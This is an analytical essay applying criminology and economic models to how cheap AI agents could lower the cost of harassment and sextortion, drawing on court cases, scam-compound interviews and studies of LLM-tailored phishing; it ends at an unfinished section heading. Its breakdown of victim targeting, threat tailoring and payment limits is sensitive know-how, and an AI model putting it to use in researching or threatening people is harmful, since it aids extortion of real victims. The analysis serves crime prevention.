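# How Cheap AI Agents Change the Opportunities for Personal Harassment and Extortion

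## Harassment and extortion as crimes of opportunity

A harasser sets out to distress or frighten a particular person, and an extortionist threatens someone to get money or obedience. Both offences have always taken work, because the offender has to pick a victim, find out what would hurt them, write the messages and keep going when the first ones fail. AI agents, which are language models that use connected tools and accounts to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction, can now do a good part of that work cheaply. Criminologists have spent some fifty years studying what happens when an offence becomes easier or harder to commit, and their research can help answer how far agents will change the amount of abuse and who suffers it.

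A fairly ordinary case shows where the work lies. In February 2021 a federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced Tyler Buchanan, a 29-year-old living in Nevada, to five years in prison for extorting at least $150,000 from men who had answered online advertisements for gay sex services. According to KFI AM 640's *Man Gets Five Years for Using Online 'Bait Ads'* (2021), he posted more than 1,300 of these advertisements over six years. His method breaks down into five steps:

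1. Find a person. Buchanan bought advertisements on Craigslist, Backpage and other sites and waited for replies, so his victims came to him.
2. Learn about them. Once a man had contacted the listed number, Buchanan searched online for personal information about him.
3. Make contact. He answered by text and steered the conversation until the man had written something sexual or had agreed to pay for sex.
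4. Apply pressure. He threatened to disclose the texts, and to report the man to the police for soliciting.
5. Collect. He demanded monthly payments of between $100 and $4,000. One Los Angeles man lost more than $22,225.

The steps do not always come in that order, and a harasser who doesn't want money can skip the last one, but an extortionist has to complete them all to get any money. Criminologists call this kind of breakdown a crime script. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019), a study of a fraud that uses other people's sexual images, lists nine scenes in the standard version, by the criminologist Derek Cornish, from preparation to exit. Five steps are enough to describe online extortion.

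Criminologists use "opportunity" to mean the conditions that let someone complete every step of a crime. Buchanan needed websites that would carry his advertisements, a phone number, public information about his callers, callers with something to hide, and a way to receive money. The criminologist Ronald Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, calls the whole set of conditions the opportunity structure. It includes the available targets and victims, the tools that make an offence possible, and what offenders believe about effort, risk and reward. Without the advertising sites, Buchanan would still have been in Nevada and, as he told the court, "desperate for money", but he would have had to work much harder for each dollar. Even with the sites, he made only $150,000 over six years, or about $25,000 a year.

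### The offences and the people who commit them

Extortion is demanding money or some other advantage under threat. Sextortion is extortion in which the threat is to release sexual images, real or fabricated. Buchanan's case falls just outside this definition because his leverage was text messages.

Harassment, unlike extortion, requires no demand. It is repeated unwanted conduct that distresses or intimidates, such as messages, fake profiles or posts about the victim. Stalking is a sustained course of such conduct that fixes on one person and puts them in fear. Its legal definition varies, but the case of Alex Scott Roberts gives a fair idea of what American federal courts look for. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chatsworth Man Sentenced to More Than 7 Years in Prison for Cyberstalking*, he received 85 months in prison for threatening two sisters in California with rape and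 murder and for threatening a teenage girl in Georgia. Court documents quoted by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, said that his messages gave the sisters good reason to fear that he would kill or badly hurt them, and that he meant to distress them severely. After one of the sisters told him she wanted no contact, he posted a fake room-for-rent listing aimed at her. That comes close to doxxing, which is publishing someone's private identifying details in order to expose them to harm.

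Who commits harassment or extortion matters at least as much as how the law classifies it. Some offenders are strangers after money. Samuel and Samson Ogoshi, two brothers in Lagos, posed as young women on hacked social media accounts and obtained sexual pictures from more than 100 victims, at least eleven of them minors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nigerian Brothers Sentenced in Sextortion Scheme that Resulted in Death of Teen*, they then threatened to send the pictures to the victims' families, friends and classmates. A 17-year-old in Michigan died as a result, and each brother was sentenced to 210 months in prison. Other strangers target someone because of an opinion, a news story or the fun of joining in, rather than for money.

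Much abuse, though, comes from people the victim knows. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) notes that current and former partners are the most common perpetrators of image-based sexual abuse, which includes sextortion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Suburban Chicago Man Sentenced to Five Years in Prison for Cyberstalking Victim* describes a man who met his victim on a dating app, wanted a relationship but did not get one, and harassed him from December 2021 to the middle of 2023. An offender like that doesn't need the first two steps, because he already knows whom he is targeting, and usually where they live and what would hurt them.

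Criminologists distinguish instrumental offenders, who want a practical gain such as money, from expressive ones, who act out of anger, obsession, a wish for status or enjoyment. The distinction is useful, but some offenders fit both categories. Terrell Ashby tricked more than 100 young women into nude video chats or explicit photographs and then demanded payment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Man Sentenced to Three Years in Prison for Sextortion Scheme*. Many paid him, but only $25 to $50. He kept tormenting them after they paid, sometimes for months, with shaming profiles in their names, which is hard to explain by money alone.

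### Choices, targets and guardians

The idea that opportunity causes crime, rather than only deciding where it happens, came partly from disappointing research at the British Home Office in the 1960s and 1970s on whether correctional treatment reformed young offenders. Clarke, who worked on the problem, recounts that the researchers found a boy's chance of running away from a hostel or training school depended more on how the institution was run than on his background or personality. This suggested that the setting might matter outside institutions too.

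Clarke and Cornish turned this into the rational choice perspective in the mid-1980s. It holds that people choose to offend to get ordinary things such as money, status, sex and excitement. The perspective borrows from economists' models of crime, which count what an offender gives up or risks in each attempt, but it does not assume, as they do, that offenders carefully maximise their gains. Clarke and Cornish thought offenders' choices were limited by time, ability and information, and were often crude. They also separated the decision to become involved in a kind of crime, which may take months and depends on a person's whole history, from the decision to commit a particular offence, which is quicker and depends mostly on immediate circumstances.

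In 1979, Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which explains crime by the circumstances that allow it rather than by offenders' motives. They argued that a crime can happen only when a likely offender meets a suitable target in the absence of a capable guardian, meaning any person or system whose presence can stop the offence. They used the theory to explain why residential burglary in the United States rose between 1960 and 1970. More homes were empty during the day because more people lived alone and more women went out to work, and televisions had become light enough to carry off. The theory could account for most of the rise without assuming that Americans had become more dishonest.

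Cohen and Felson wrote about crimes of direct physical contact, so applying their theory to the internet extends it. The offender no longer needs to be in the same place as the victim, only to be able to reach them, and the guardian may be a moderator, a bank or a phone company. Some evidence supports this extension. *Cybercrime Victimization Among Young Adult Males Aged 18–20* (2026) reports that Griffith and colleagues applied a version of the theory to people aged 18 to 25. They found that online dating was associated with a higher risk of several kinds of cybercrime, and that using privacy settings and changing passwords was associated with a lower risk. These are correlations, and careful people may differ from careless ones in other ways.

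Situational crime prevention is the practical side of both theories: it changes the circumstances of an offence and leaves the offender's character to others. Clarke's first list of techniques aimed at effort, risk and reward. He and Ross Homel later added the removal of excuses, and in 2003 Cornish and Clarke arrived at the present 25 techniques, which the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) sorts into five groups:

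- Increase the effort. Linning, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Police Solve All Crime Problems?*, count the work of acquiring knowledge and skill as effort, along with the physical kind.
- Increase the risk. This covers arrest and punishment, and also what an offender stands to lose in affection, employment or self-respect. Offenders pay much more attention to the immediate chance of being caught than to the length of a later sentence, according to Clarke.
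- Reduce the reward, whether that is money, status or anything else the offender gets from the act.
- Reduce provocations, such as insults or pressure from friends, that push someone into acting.
- Remove excuses, the stories that let offenders off the hook in their own eyes. "He deserved it" is one of Clarke's examples, and it would serve most harassers.

The people who can reduce opportunities for crime are usually those who control the setting, and the police seldom do. Linning and colleagues show this with motels and scrap yards, and online it applies to social networks, payment companies and the firms that run AI models. They also cite John Eck and Rob Guerette's review of 149 evaluations of measures at physical places, 77% of which found that the measure reduced crime. That is a good record, but it may not carry over to online harassment, because a harassment campaign doesn't have an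 owner and an address as a motel does.

When a measure blocks an offence, offenders may switch to another place, time, target, method or type of crime, which is called displacement. Offending may also fall beyond the places or targets the measure was meant to protect, which is called diffusion of benefits.

### Whether angry people calculate

One objection to treating harassment as a crime of opportunity is that the idea fits thieves but not the people who frighten their victims most. A man who sends his former partner a hundred messages in a night is not weighing risks against rewards, and he may know that he will be caught.

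Clarke concedes that the economist's calculating offender does not fit the reckless nature of much crime. He claims only that even an enraged or single-minded offender pays some attention to how risky and difficult the act looks at the time. A hasty and stupid choice can still depend on what is available. Clarke gives the example of homicide, much of which happens in rage, though its rate depends heavily on how easily people can get handguns. He also cites obscene phone calls, which fell in New Jersey after Caller ID began to show the caller's number.

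Anything a person does can be redescribed as a choice, so the theory risks becoming impossible to refute. But it does make a testable prediction about rates. If making an act harder or riskier left the number of such acts unchanged, the theory would be wrong about that offence. The prediction has held up many times for theft and robbery. For abuse by partners, the evidence was thin when Clarke wrote. He could point to an English programme that gave personal alarms to repeat victims of domestic violence, and he called the results encouraging. His reply therefore holds for some expressive offenders but is less certain for the most obsessed. The distinction between the two kinds of decision helps here. A change of circumstances may not stop a man from wanting to punish his former partner, but how often he acts on that wish, through how many accounts and for how many months can still depend on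 how much trouble it is.

### What an AI agent adds

According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), some writers on AI use "agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over the order of work. The stricter usage is the relevant one for crime. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, defines an agent as software in which a language model keeps its memory between sessions, makes multi-step plans, uses outside tools and services, and acts without a human approving each step. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a system as working in a loop, in which the model observes the situation, plans, uses a tool, updates its memory and checks the result.

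A scripted bot has none of this flexibility. It can send ten thousand copies of a message but cannot answer an unexpected question. A chatbot can answer the question, but a person has to carry the text back and forth. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes criminals working this way. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams, in which workers spend weeks building a false friendship or romance before steering the victim into a fraudulent investment. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers pasted in the victim's messages and copied out the replies. An agent can do the copying and pasting itself, so no worker has to sit there.

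An AI agent can plausibly take over most of the first three steps. The Ogoshi brothers researched their victims' homes, schools, workplaces, families and friends themselves, and people build agents for this kind of searching and note-keeping. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of the staff only opened conversations and built trust, mostly from scripts. Sextortion may no longer need the conversation. Wyss and colleagues point out that before image generators, the offender had to coax a sexual picture out of the victim, typically through contact on two or more platforms. Now an offender can fabricate one from an ordinary social media photograph, and the first message can be the threat. The shorter exchange takes less effort and lowers the offender's risk, because it leaves investigators fewer traces.

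It is less clear whether offenders would use AI to pressure victims. In the scam compounds, workers hand the victim to a senior specialist to extract the money, and insiders described that stage as too important to leave to a machine. But someone like Ashby, asking for $25 at a time, has much less to lose from a clumsy message than a syndicate that has put weeks into one rich victim, and might let software make the threats.

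Collecting the money looks like the hardest step to hand over to an AI agent. Wyss and colleagues know of no effect of generative AI on the payment stage of sextortion. The money has to arrive in an account, which usually involves other people and a financial company. In one sextortion case, the U.S. Department of Justice called a convicted money launderer the "financial middleman" of the scheme. Prosecutors separately charged five people in the United States with conspiring to launder money in connection with the Ogoshi case.

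In all of these cases a person still decides to offend. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, borrows a division of AI crime into crimes with AI, against AI and by AI, and doubts that theories made for humans will explain what autonomous agents do to one another. Harassment and extortion by a person who uses an agent belong to the first group, where the older theories can reasonably be applied. Agents change the price of each step, but price was still an obstacle as recently as 2025. Gressel's insiders said that trafficked workers cost less than model access, though Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices to remove this obstacle.

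AI agents save different offenders different kinds of work. A stranger after money gains most from automated searching and first messages, because they let him try more people. A rejected suitor has one target and needs no research. If anything has held him back, it is the hours it takes to keep writing, and an agent can keep writing while he sleeps.

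## What economic theory predicts when each attempt costs less

The stranger after money is easier to analyse than the rejected suitor because his costs and reward are both in dollars. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy model of his decision, applied to malicious software. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the fixed cost of finding a weakness and building something that exploits it. The fixed cost explains why most attacks are generic. An attacker who spends thousands of dollars on preparation needs a great many victims to earn it back, and tailoring the attack to each of them would cost too much.

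Extorting individuals has a different cost structure. Setting up is fairly cheap, and most of the cost comes round again with each new victim, in hours of searching and writing. So the useful version of the model concerns a single person:

expected gain = (chance of payment × payment) − cost per target − (chance of being caught × penalty)

The expected gain is the average gain over many attempts, and the cost per target is the money and human time spent on one attempt against one person. The last term can stay at zero for now.

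In an example with invented numbers, a threat has a 1% chance of yielding $200, so it is worth $2 on average. If making it takes $50 worth of the offender's time, he loses $48 per attempt and has no reason to try. If an agent can do the same work for $0.50 of computing, he gains $1.50. An attempt is profitable on average when the chance of payment exceeds the cost divided by the payment. That threshold is 25% for the $50 attempt and 0.25% for the $0.50 one.

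Now take a population of 10,000 people who differ in how likely they are to pay.

| People | Chance of paying $200 | Average payment | Gain per attempt at $50 | Gain per attempt at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | $60 | $10 | $59.50 |
| 90 | 5% | $10 | −$40 | $9.50 |
| 900 | 1% | $2 | −$48 | $1.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.1% | $0.20 | −$49.80 | −$0.30 |

In this example, an extortionist would find ten people worth threatening if each attempt cost $50, and 1,000 if it cost $0.50. The number who pay would rise only from three to sixteen or seventeen, because the additional people are less likely to pay than the first ten. Counting only those who pay would understate the harm, since threats also frighten people who don't pay, who make up more than 98% of those threatened at $0.50.

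Fifty cents is a high estimate of the cost. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten language models played the seller in a common scam, in which the buyer pays for delivery of a free item that never arrives. Models also played the buyers, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would pay. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 for both sides together, or about a cent and a half each. At that price, even the 9,000 least promising people in the table would be worth a message, though a real extortionist would also have to pay for research on each of them.

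Cheaper attempts probably won't make each payment much larger. Experts who estimated ransoms for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) thought that a firm's payment depends on its means and hardly at all on the attacker's skill, and the same is likely true when the victim is a teenager with $80. Lower costs mostly increase the number of people who are profitable to extort, and *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about small companies.

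### Reach against tailoring

Attackers have traditionally had to choose between reaching many people and studying each one. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley called an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked costs much less than twice as much, and non-scalable if the cost doubles too. His example of a scalable attack is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. At the minimum wage, $2,800 would pay for one hour of work on each of 386 people. To match the spammer's earnings, an attacker working this way would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per person.

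The spammer could not have profitably paid people to tailor his emails. Herley cites an experiment with phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or opening a harmful link. Generic messages worked on 16% of recipients and tailored ones on 72%. But each spam email earned so little that even this 4.5-fold improvement would have justified spending no more than $0.00002 extra per message, which is less than any human labour costs. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a dog's name may now and then open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

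An attacker who spends time on each victim must therefore look for people who are visibly worth much more than average. Few people are (under 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, by Herley's figure), and Herley thinks this is why most people escape targeted attacks even when they neglect basic precautions.

Agents weaken this protection by making tailoring cheap. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) reports a field test on about 7,700 people as part of a university's awareness training. The system searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message from what it found. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for machine-tailored ones and 24.2% for human-tailored ones. Machine tailoring cost about $0.03 per email.

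Three cents an email is still 1,500 times what Herley's spammer could have afforded, so we shouldn't expect all spam to become personal. Machine tailoring raises the click rate by 6.1 percentage points, so it breaks even when a click is worth about $0.50. If a person needed an hour at minimum wage to write each tailored email, the 20.3-point increase would pay only when a click was worth at least about $36. Tailoring emails to the many people whose clicks are worth between those two amounts used to lose money and is now profitable.

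The costs of phishing roughly carry over to extortion, but the click rates don't, because clicking a link is a much smaller step than paying an extortionist. Tailoring probably matters more in extortion than in phishing. A threat has to involve something the victim cares about, and one that names her sister and her employer is harder to dismiss than one that could have been sent to anyone.

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to let attackers target many people while tailoring each attack to its victim. In May 2025 they judged most of their demonstrations too expensive to be profitable; one search of a company's old emails for blackmail material would have cost several thousand dollars. But they also reported that the price of a given level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years. Model errors needn't make attacks unprofitable, since an attacker whose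 software fails one time in ten loses only about a tenth of his takings. The trade-off between reach and quality remains, though, because human writers got more than twice as many clicks as the models did, so a wealthy victim may still be worth a person's time.

### Why implausible messages made sense

In a catalogue of emails offering strangers a share of a stranded fortune, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. Mentioning Nigeria now warns most readers off, but Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that this implausibility is useful to the scammer. His argument depends on the price of labour.

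Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply begins a long correspondence that somebody has to conduct by hand. Herley calls a person who corresponds for two weeks and then backs out a false positive, meaning a target who takes effort and yields nothing. Perhaps one person in 10,000 or 100,000 will send money, so the scam becomes unprofitable if many of the others reply. An absurd story discourages sceptical people from replying. A more believable one would attract more replies and more people who pay, but it would make less profit because of the extra time spent on those who don't.

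Herley treats this as a classification problem. The swindler scores each person and approaches everyone above the threshold that maximizes profit. That threshold depends on the ratio of non-payers to payers, multiplied by the ratio of the cost of a failed attempt to the net gain from a successful one. To put Herley's figures in dollars, suppose a payment is $200, an attempt costs $20, and the swindler, given one payer and one non-payer, can tell which is which nine times out of ten. If 1,000 people in a population of 10,000 would pay when approached, his best strategy is to approach about 2,460 people, of whom 818 pay. If only 100 would pay, he should approach just 163, of whom 34 pay. The other 66 escape because he would have to approach too many non-payers to reach them profitably. A tenfold drop in potential payers therefore cuts the number of actual payers 24-fold.

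Because the two ratios multiply, a tenfold drop in the cost of an attempt offsets payers being about ten times rarer. With attempts at $2 and the same 100 potential payers, under the formula the swindler approaches about 1,880 people, and 82 of them pay. Attempts rise more than elevenfold and payers about two and a half times, the same lopsided growth as in the first example.

In the romance-baiting scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, each victim takes weeks or months of work. If an agent holds the conversations for pennies, the swindler has much less reason to scare off doubters. We should then expect first messages to become more believable, with fewer of the clumsy signs people have learned to look for.

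Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may be copying an old template because it is cheap, while a few better-written emails make most of the money. This explanation may well be right, but it leads to the same forecast. If the bad emails come from people who can't afford better ones, a model that writes well for almost nothing will improve their emails too.

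Herley also saw a use for false positives in defence, since decoys who answer but never pay waste the offender's effort. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes language-model agents that do this by posing as victims or accomplices. If the offender also uses an agent, a decoy wastes only computing instead of hours of a person's time, so it will do less damage unless it draws a person into the conversation.

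Extortion differs from the Nigerian email scam in a way that helps the victim. Someone who grows suspicious of the email and stops replying has only wasted the swindler's time, but someone who refuses a threat may report it.

### What holds the volume down

If a conversation costs a cent and a half, then under the formula it is profitable to target everyone. Several factors prevent or at least slow attacks on that scale, some more effectively than others.

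The need for somebody to receive the money is probably the most solid limit. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) examines stolen bank passwords, which are plentiful and sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. A thief needs money mules, people who accept the transfer and send the money on in a form that the bank can't reverse, often without knowing what they are part of. Each mule can receive only one or two payments before transfers start to bounce, so the thefts can grow only as fast as the thief recruits mules.

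An extortion victim sends the money herself, which makes the payment harder to undo, but the extortionist still needs somewhere to receive it. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* reports that scam proceeds commonly move through mule accounts, whose holders have often been tricked by fake job offers or romances. Squire left all of this out of the experiment, and notes that a working scam would also need a real listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

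Suppose the offender in the worked example has three mules, each good for two payments, so he can collect at most six payments. On average, three will come from the ten people most likely to pay and three from sixty of the ninety people in the next group. He therefore threatens 70 people instead of 1,000, and clears $1,165 before paying the mules instead of $2,800. That is still seven times as many people as he would have threatened by hand. But if the computing cost per person then falls from $0.50 to 1.5 cents, he still threatens the same 70, because he can't collect any more payments.

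The number of payments that mules can carry limits extortion more than the price they charge. A mule who keeps 40% of a $200 payment leaves the offender $120, and a 1% chance of $120 is still worth more than the $0.50 an attempt costs. Agents could weaken this limit, because offenders recruit mules by talking to them and agents can do that too. If agents make recruitment cheap as well, banks and payment companies will have to do more to hold down the volume of extortion.

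Victims are also a shared resource. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compare phishing to fishing in open water, where nobody can fence off the stock. The pool of money that people could be tricked out of is finite, and each dollar stolen often shrinks it by more than a dollar, because people who have lost money guard the rest more carefully. New phishers keep arriving until an hour of phishing pays no better than an hour of other work, which leaves the average phisher no better off than in another job. When a new tool makes phishing cheaper, the first to use it do well for a while. Then everyone else adopts it, total effort rises, and the total amount stolen falls.

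That last step holds only if phishers are already overfishing. Suppose, in the simplest version of the model, that the return to an hour of effort falls in a straight line from $100, when nobody is phishing, to nothing, when the pool is exhausted. If an hour costs the phisher $80, effort settles at a fifth of the level that would exhaust the pool. At $50 an hour, effort is two and a half times as high as at $80, and total takings are more than 50% higher. At $10, effort is four and a half times as high as at $80, but takings are only a little over half as large. Cheaper attempts increase effort in every case, but whether they raise or lower total takings depends on how crowded the field was to begin with.

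For extortion, crowding would reduce victims' attention to threats and their belief in them. This is an inference from the model, with no measurements to support it. Someone who gets one threatening message in her life will read it in alarm, while someone who gets thirty a week may stop opening them. Paying also makes sense only if the victim believes that the offender has the pictures, would release them, and will leave her alone afterwards. If five extortionists are writing to her at once, paying one does not stop the other four. As fabricated images become common, the people who receive them may also take them less seriously, which would weaken the threat.

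I would not rely too heavily on this limit, because people learn slowly and unevenly. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* noted in 2010 that mass attacks had been around for nearly twenty years and most users were fairly familiar with them, yet they continued because they still worked to some degree. Every year a new group of teenagers gets phones without ever having heard of sextortion. Past victims don't always become harder targets either. Herley suggests that people who have fallen for one scam may be more likely to fall for a follow-up that offers to recover their losses.

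Detection is the remaining limit, and it brings back the last term of the formula. Herley's work on false positives treats the risk of arrest as negligible for internet attackers, but he observes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that attacks on millions of people are very visible and alert defenders and rival criminals. Suppose each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a penalty that the offender values at $2,000, whether that is a fine, frozen money or the loss of accounts he took months to build. This adds $2 to the expected cost of an attempt. The ten best targets are worth almost as much as before, but the 900 people with a 1% chance of paying are no longer worth threatening, which leaves 100. A small risk can rule out most cheap attempts because their expected profit is small. But a high volume of attempts only raises the risk if someone connects them to each other, and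 a thousand differently worded threats from different accounts are harder to connect than a thousand copies of one.

### When the reward is not money

Carlini and colleagues model only attackers who want money, as does Herley. A man who wants to frighten his former partner doesn't care that he can now afford to target 900 other people.

The limits also change for an offender who only wants to cause harm. Herley discusses the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping his devices, and who lost no money directly. Herley doubts that the attackers could have turned what they had into cash, but they didn't need to, because the damage was their whole reward. Such an offender needs no payment and no money mule, so the firmest limit on extortion doesn't apply to him. He also doesn't need the victim to believe him about what will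 happen after payment. Being one of many harassers doesn't make him less successful, and may even please him.

Apart from any risk he perceives, the work of writing restrains him. Thirty messages a day at five minutes each take two and a half hours, on top of a job. Tiredness and boredom get in the way, and anger often cools in the hours between messages. No source measures how much harassment this prevents. When he writes by hand, he has to decide to go on with every message, but an agent keeps sending them until he decides to stop it, which may be weeks after he has lost interest.

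Cheap AI agents could also bring in people who would otherwise never have started. Most grudges are small. A restaurant owner may resent a reviewer enough to spend ten minutes on revenge but not ten hours, and at present the owner can't do much in ten minutes. These grudges are the counterpart of the 900 people in the table, because there are many of them and each was too minor to be worth acting on.

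However, some harassers enjoy composing the insult and watching for the reply, so an agent that did this for them might have little appeal. *A Profitless Endeavor* lists emotional ties among the reasons people stay in an unprofitable activity. It finds no such ties in phishing, but they are a fair description of stalking, and a stalker who already gives up his evenings and risks prison is not deciding on the basis of time and risk. Agents should therefore make the most difference to offenders who want a result, such as driving someone off a platform or out of a job, and care little how it comes about.

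### The predictions that survive

The safest of these predictions is that more people will receive threats. It follows from the simple formula, Herley's classification model and the fishing model, and none of the limits brings the number back to its level when humans did all the work. With collection capped, the offender in the example still threatened seven times as many people, and with a small risk of punishment, ten times as many. I am almost as confident that the people threatened will be ordinary people who were never worth an hour of an offender's time. I expect believable, tailored messages wherever a successful threat is worth more than about a dollar.

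A large rise in the total amount extorted is much less certain. It requires offenders to find ways of collecting the money, and victims to keep paying as threats multiply. Expressive offenders may plausibly run some longer campaigns and start them over smaller grudges, but these forecasts rest on reasoning alone. If the theory is right, attempts will grow several times faster than payments, so figures for money lost will understate the growth in attempts.

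## What happened when earlier technologies made abuse easier or riskier

The calculations about low-effort attempts use invented numbers, but data on phones, email and social media can provide some real ones. Several times since the 1980s, a new technology has changed how easy or risky it was to bother strangers. Each change is a natural experiment, an event that nobody staged for research but that still allows a comparison between before and after, or between places with and without the technology. These comparisons are always imperfect because other things change at the same time, and in the best-documented case the new technology also changed which complaints were recorded.

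### Caller ID and the anonymous caller

Until the late 1980s, a man who made obscene phone calls ran almost no risk. The woman who answered couldn't see his number, and the phone company would look for it only if he persisted. To find it, the company attached a device called a trap to her line and compared its record with her log of the calls. *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers* (Clarke, 1990) reports that customers complained to the Bell telephone system about 52,334 abusive calls in October 1967, and that 78 of those calls led to convictions.

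New Jersey Bell then introduced two services that took away some of this anonymity. Caller ID showed the number of each incoming call on a display unit, which cost about $70 plus $6.50 a month. Call Trace needed no equipment. Right after an unpleasant call, a customer could dial a code and pay $1 to have the company record the number, which it would release only to the authorities.

The company first offered Caller ID in Hudson County, to about 200,000 customers, at the end of 1987. In the first six months fewer than 1% subscribed, yet the number of traps fell by a third compared with the same period a year earlier. In the rest of the state, requests for traps rose by more than 50%. A caller in Hudson County had less than a 1% chance of reaching a phone with a display, so if the service deterred callers, it did so mostly through what they believed about the risk. Clarke thought the belief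 might not last. When Britain introduced the breathalyzer, drunk driving fell sharply and then climbed back, presumably as drivers learned how unlikely they were to be caught. He also noted that the rise elsewhere could mean callers had switched to numbers outside the county.

By 1989 he could check both possibilities. Both services were now available in 57 telephone exchange areas with about 1.6 million customers, and 155 areas had neither. He compared June to September 1989 with the same months of 1988. Traps in the equipped areas fell by about 70%, but much of that was because the company could now open a "call trace case" instead, and those rose from about ten a month to about 300. Traps and call trace cases combined fell by about 25% in the equipped areas and by about 4% in the others. So the decline had outlasted the novelty, and callers did not seem to have moved to the areas without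 the technology. If anything, 25% is slightly low, because six of the 57 areas were the original Hudson County ones, which had presumably improved before the comparison began.

Clarke also compared customers' reasons for requesting traps, using 352 requests from areas with Caller ID and 359 from the rest of the state. Overall, 34% concerned callers who rang and hung up, 26% threats, 20% harassment and 15% obscene calls, and the two groups did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against the objection that angry people don't weigh risks, because if Caller ID had discouraged only pranksters, threats should have made up a larger share of the remaining requests in the areas that had it. However, a sample of a few hundred requests could miss a modest difference.

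All of these figures measure what the phone company did, and nobody counted the abusive calls. The police had to request a call trace case, usually after three to five successful traces, so a woman who received two obscene calls and traced both would probably not appear in the total. Customers used Call Trace 23,728 times in October 1989, compared with about 300 cases a month. Phone company employees may also have recommended Caller ID where they once would have offered a trap, and customers who could see a caller's number could warn him off themselves. Clarke concluded that only a survey of customers with and without the technology could show whether abusive calls had become rarer. Yet Bichler and Clarke's *Eliminating Pay Phone Toll Fraud at the Port Authority Bus Terminal* later cited the same study as finding that Caller ID reduced obscene calls.

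Some deterrent effect is still the most likely explanation, given the contrast between the two sets of areas. Its size is unknown, and a good part of the 25% could be complaints that customers had learned to handle on their own, which would benefit them but would not be deterrence.

Caller ID also put some callers at risk. It reveals the number of a woman calling from a refuge for battered women as well as a harasser's, and it may discourage people from calling hotlines. One solution was to let callers block the display, but New Jersey Bell objected that this would cost $9 million to $15 million and undermine the deterrent to harassers. In November 1989, Pennsylvania's regulator chose to allow blocking for people at risk, such as women in refuges. Clarke mentions a more radical option of offering only Call Trace, which would give the number to the authorities and never to the customer. Phone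 companies resisted this because Caller ID was popular and brought in money.

### When the number on the display stopped being reliable

Britain had a similar experience a few years later. CJM's *Malicious callers get the message* (1995) describes a 20% drop in malicious calls reported to the phone company BT after it introduced a caller display and let customers dial 1471 for free to get the last caller's number. Complaints began to fall as soon as BT announced the services, months before anyone could use them, which again suggests that callers reacted to what they had heard. This evidence is weaker than New Jersey's because the figure came from a press release by the company selling the display and had no comparison group.

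British callers could withhold their number by dialing 141 before it. A Home Office paper, summarized in CJM, warned that this might limit the effect of caller display, but BT replied that it could still trace withheld calls if the police asked. About 2,500 malicious callers had been prosecuted or cautioned since mid-1992. The paper drew on four surveys and found that a minority of victims received most of the calls and that most offenders probably knew the women they rang. Repeated calls to one person are the easiest to trace, and a man whose victim would recognize his number has more to lose from caller display than a stranger does.

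A recipient who sees a withheld number at least knows that the caller is hiding. Internet calling, which spread in the 2000s, let callers use software to display any number they liked. Callers now commonly display a number from the recipient's own area so that the call looks like a neighbor's. Caller ID had made abuse riskier for callers only while the displayed number was accurate, and the old telephone network had kept it accurate without anyone needing to protect it.

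Internet calling also made calls extremely cheap, and robocalls, which are automated calls that play a recorded message, became a mass nuisance. YouMail, an American company that makes call-blocking software, estimates from its users' phones that Americans received about 30 billion robocalls in 2017 and 58.5 billion in 2019. These totals include appointment reminders and debt collection calls as well as fraud. Calls had already been cheap for years by 2017, so falling prices alone can't explain why the number nearly doubled in two years.

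YouMail's estimate of yearly robocalls in the United States fell to about 46 billion in 2020, although the price of a call had not changed. The steepest drop came in the spring, when the pandemic closed call centers. A fraudulent robocall only finds people willing to talk, and a worker then has to talk to them, so there was less reason to dial when the workers went home. Lawful callers such as debt collectors also cut back, which accounts for some of the fall. In 2021 large American phone companies had to start verifying that a caller was entitled to the number on display. YouMail's estimate nevertheless stayed above 50 billion a year through 2024, partly because calls could still enter through carriers and older lines that the verification didn't cover.

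### Spam and bulk sextortion

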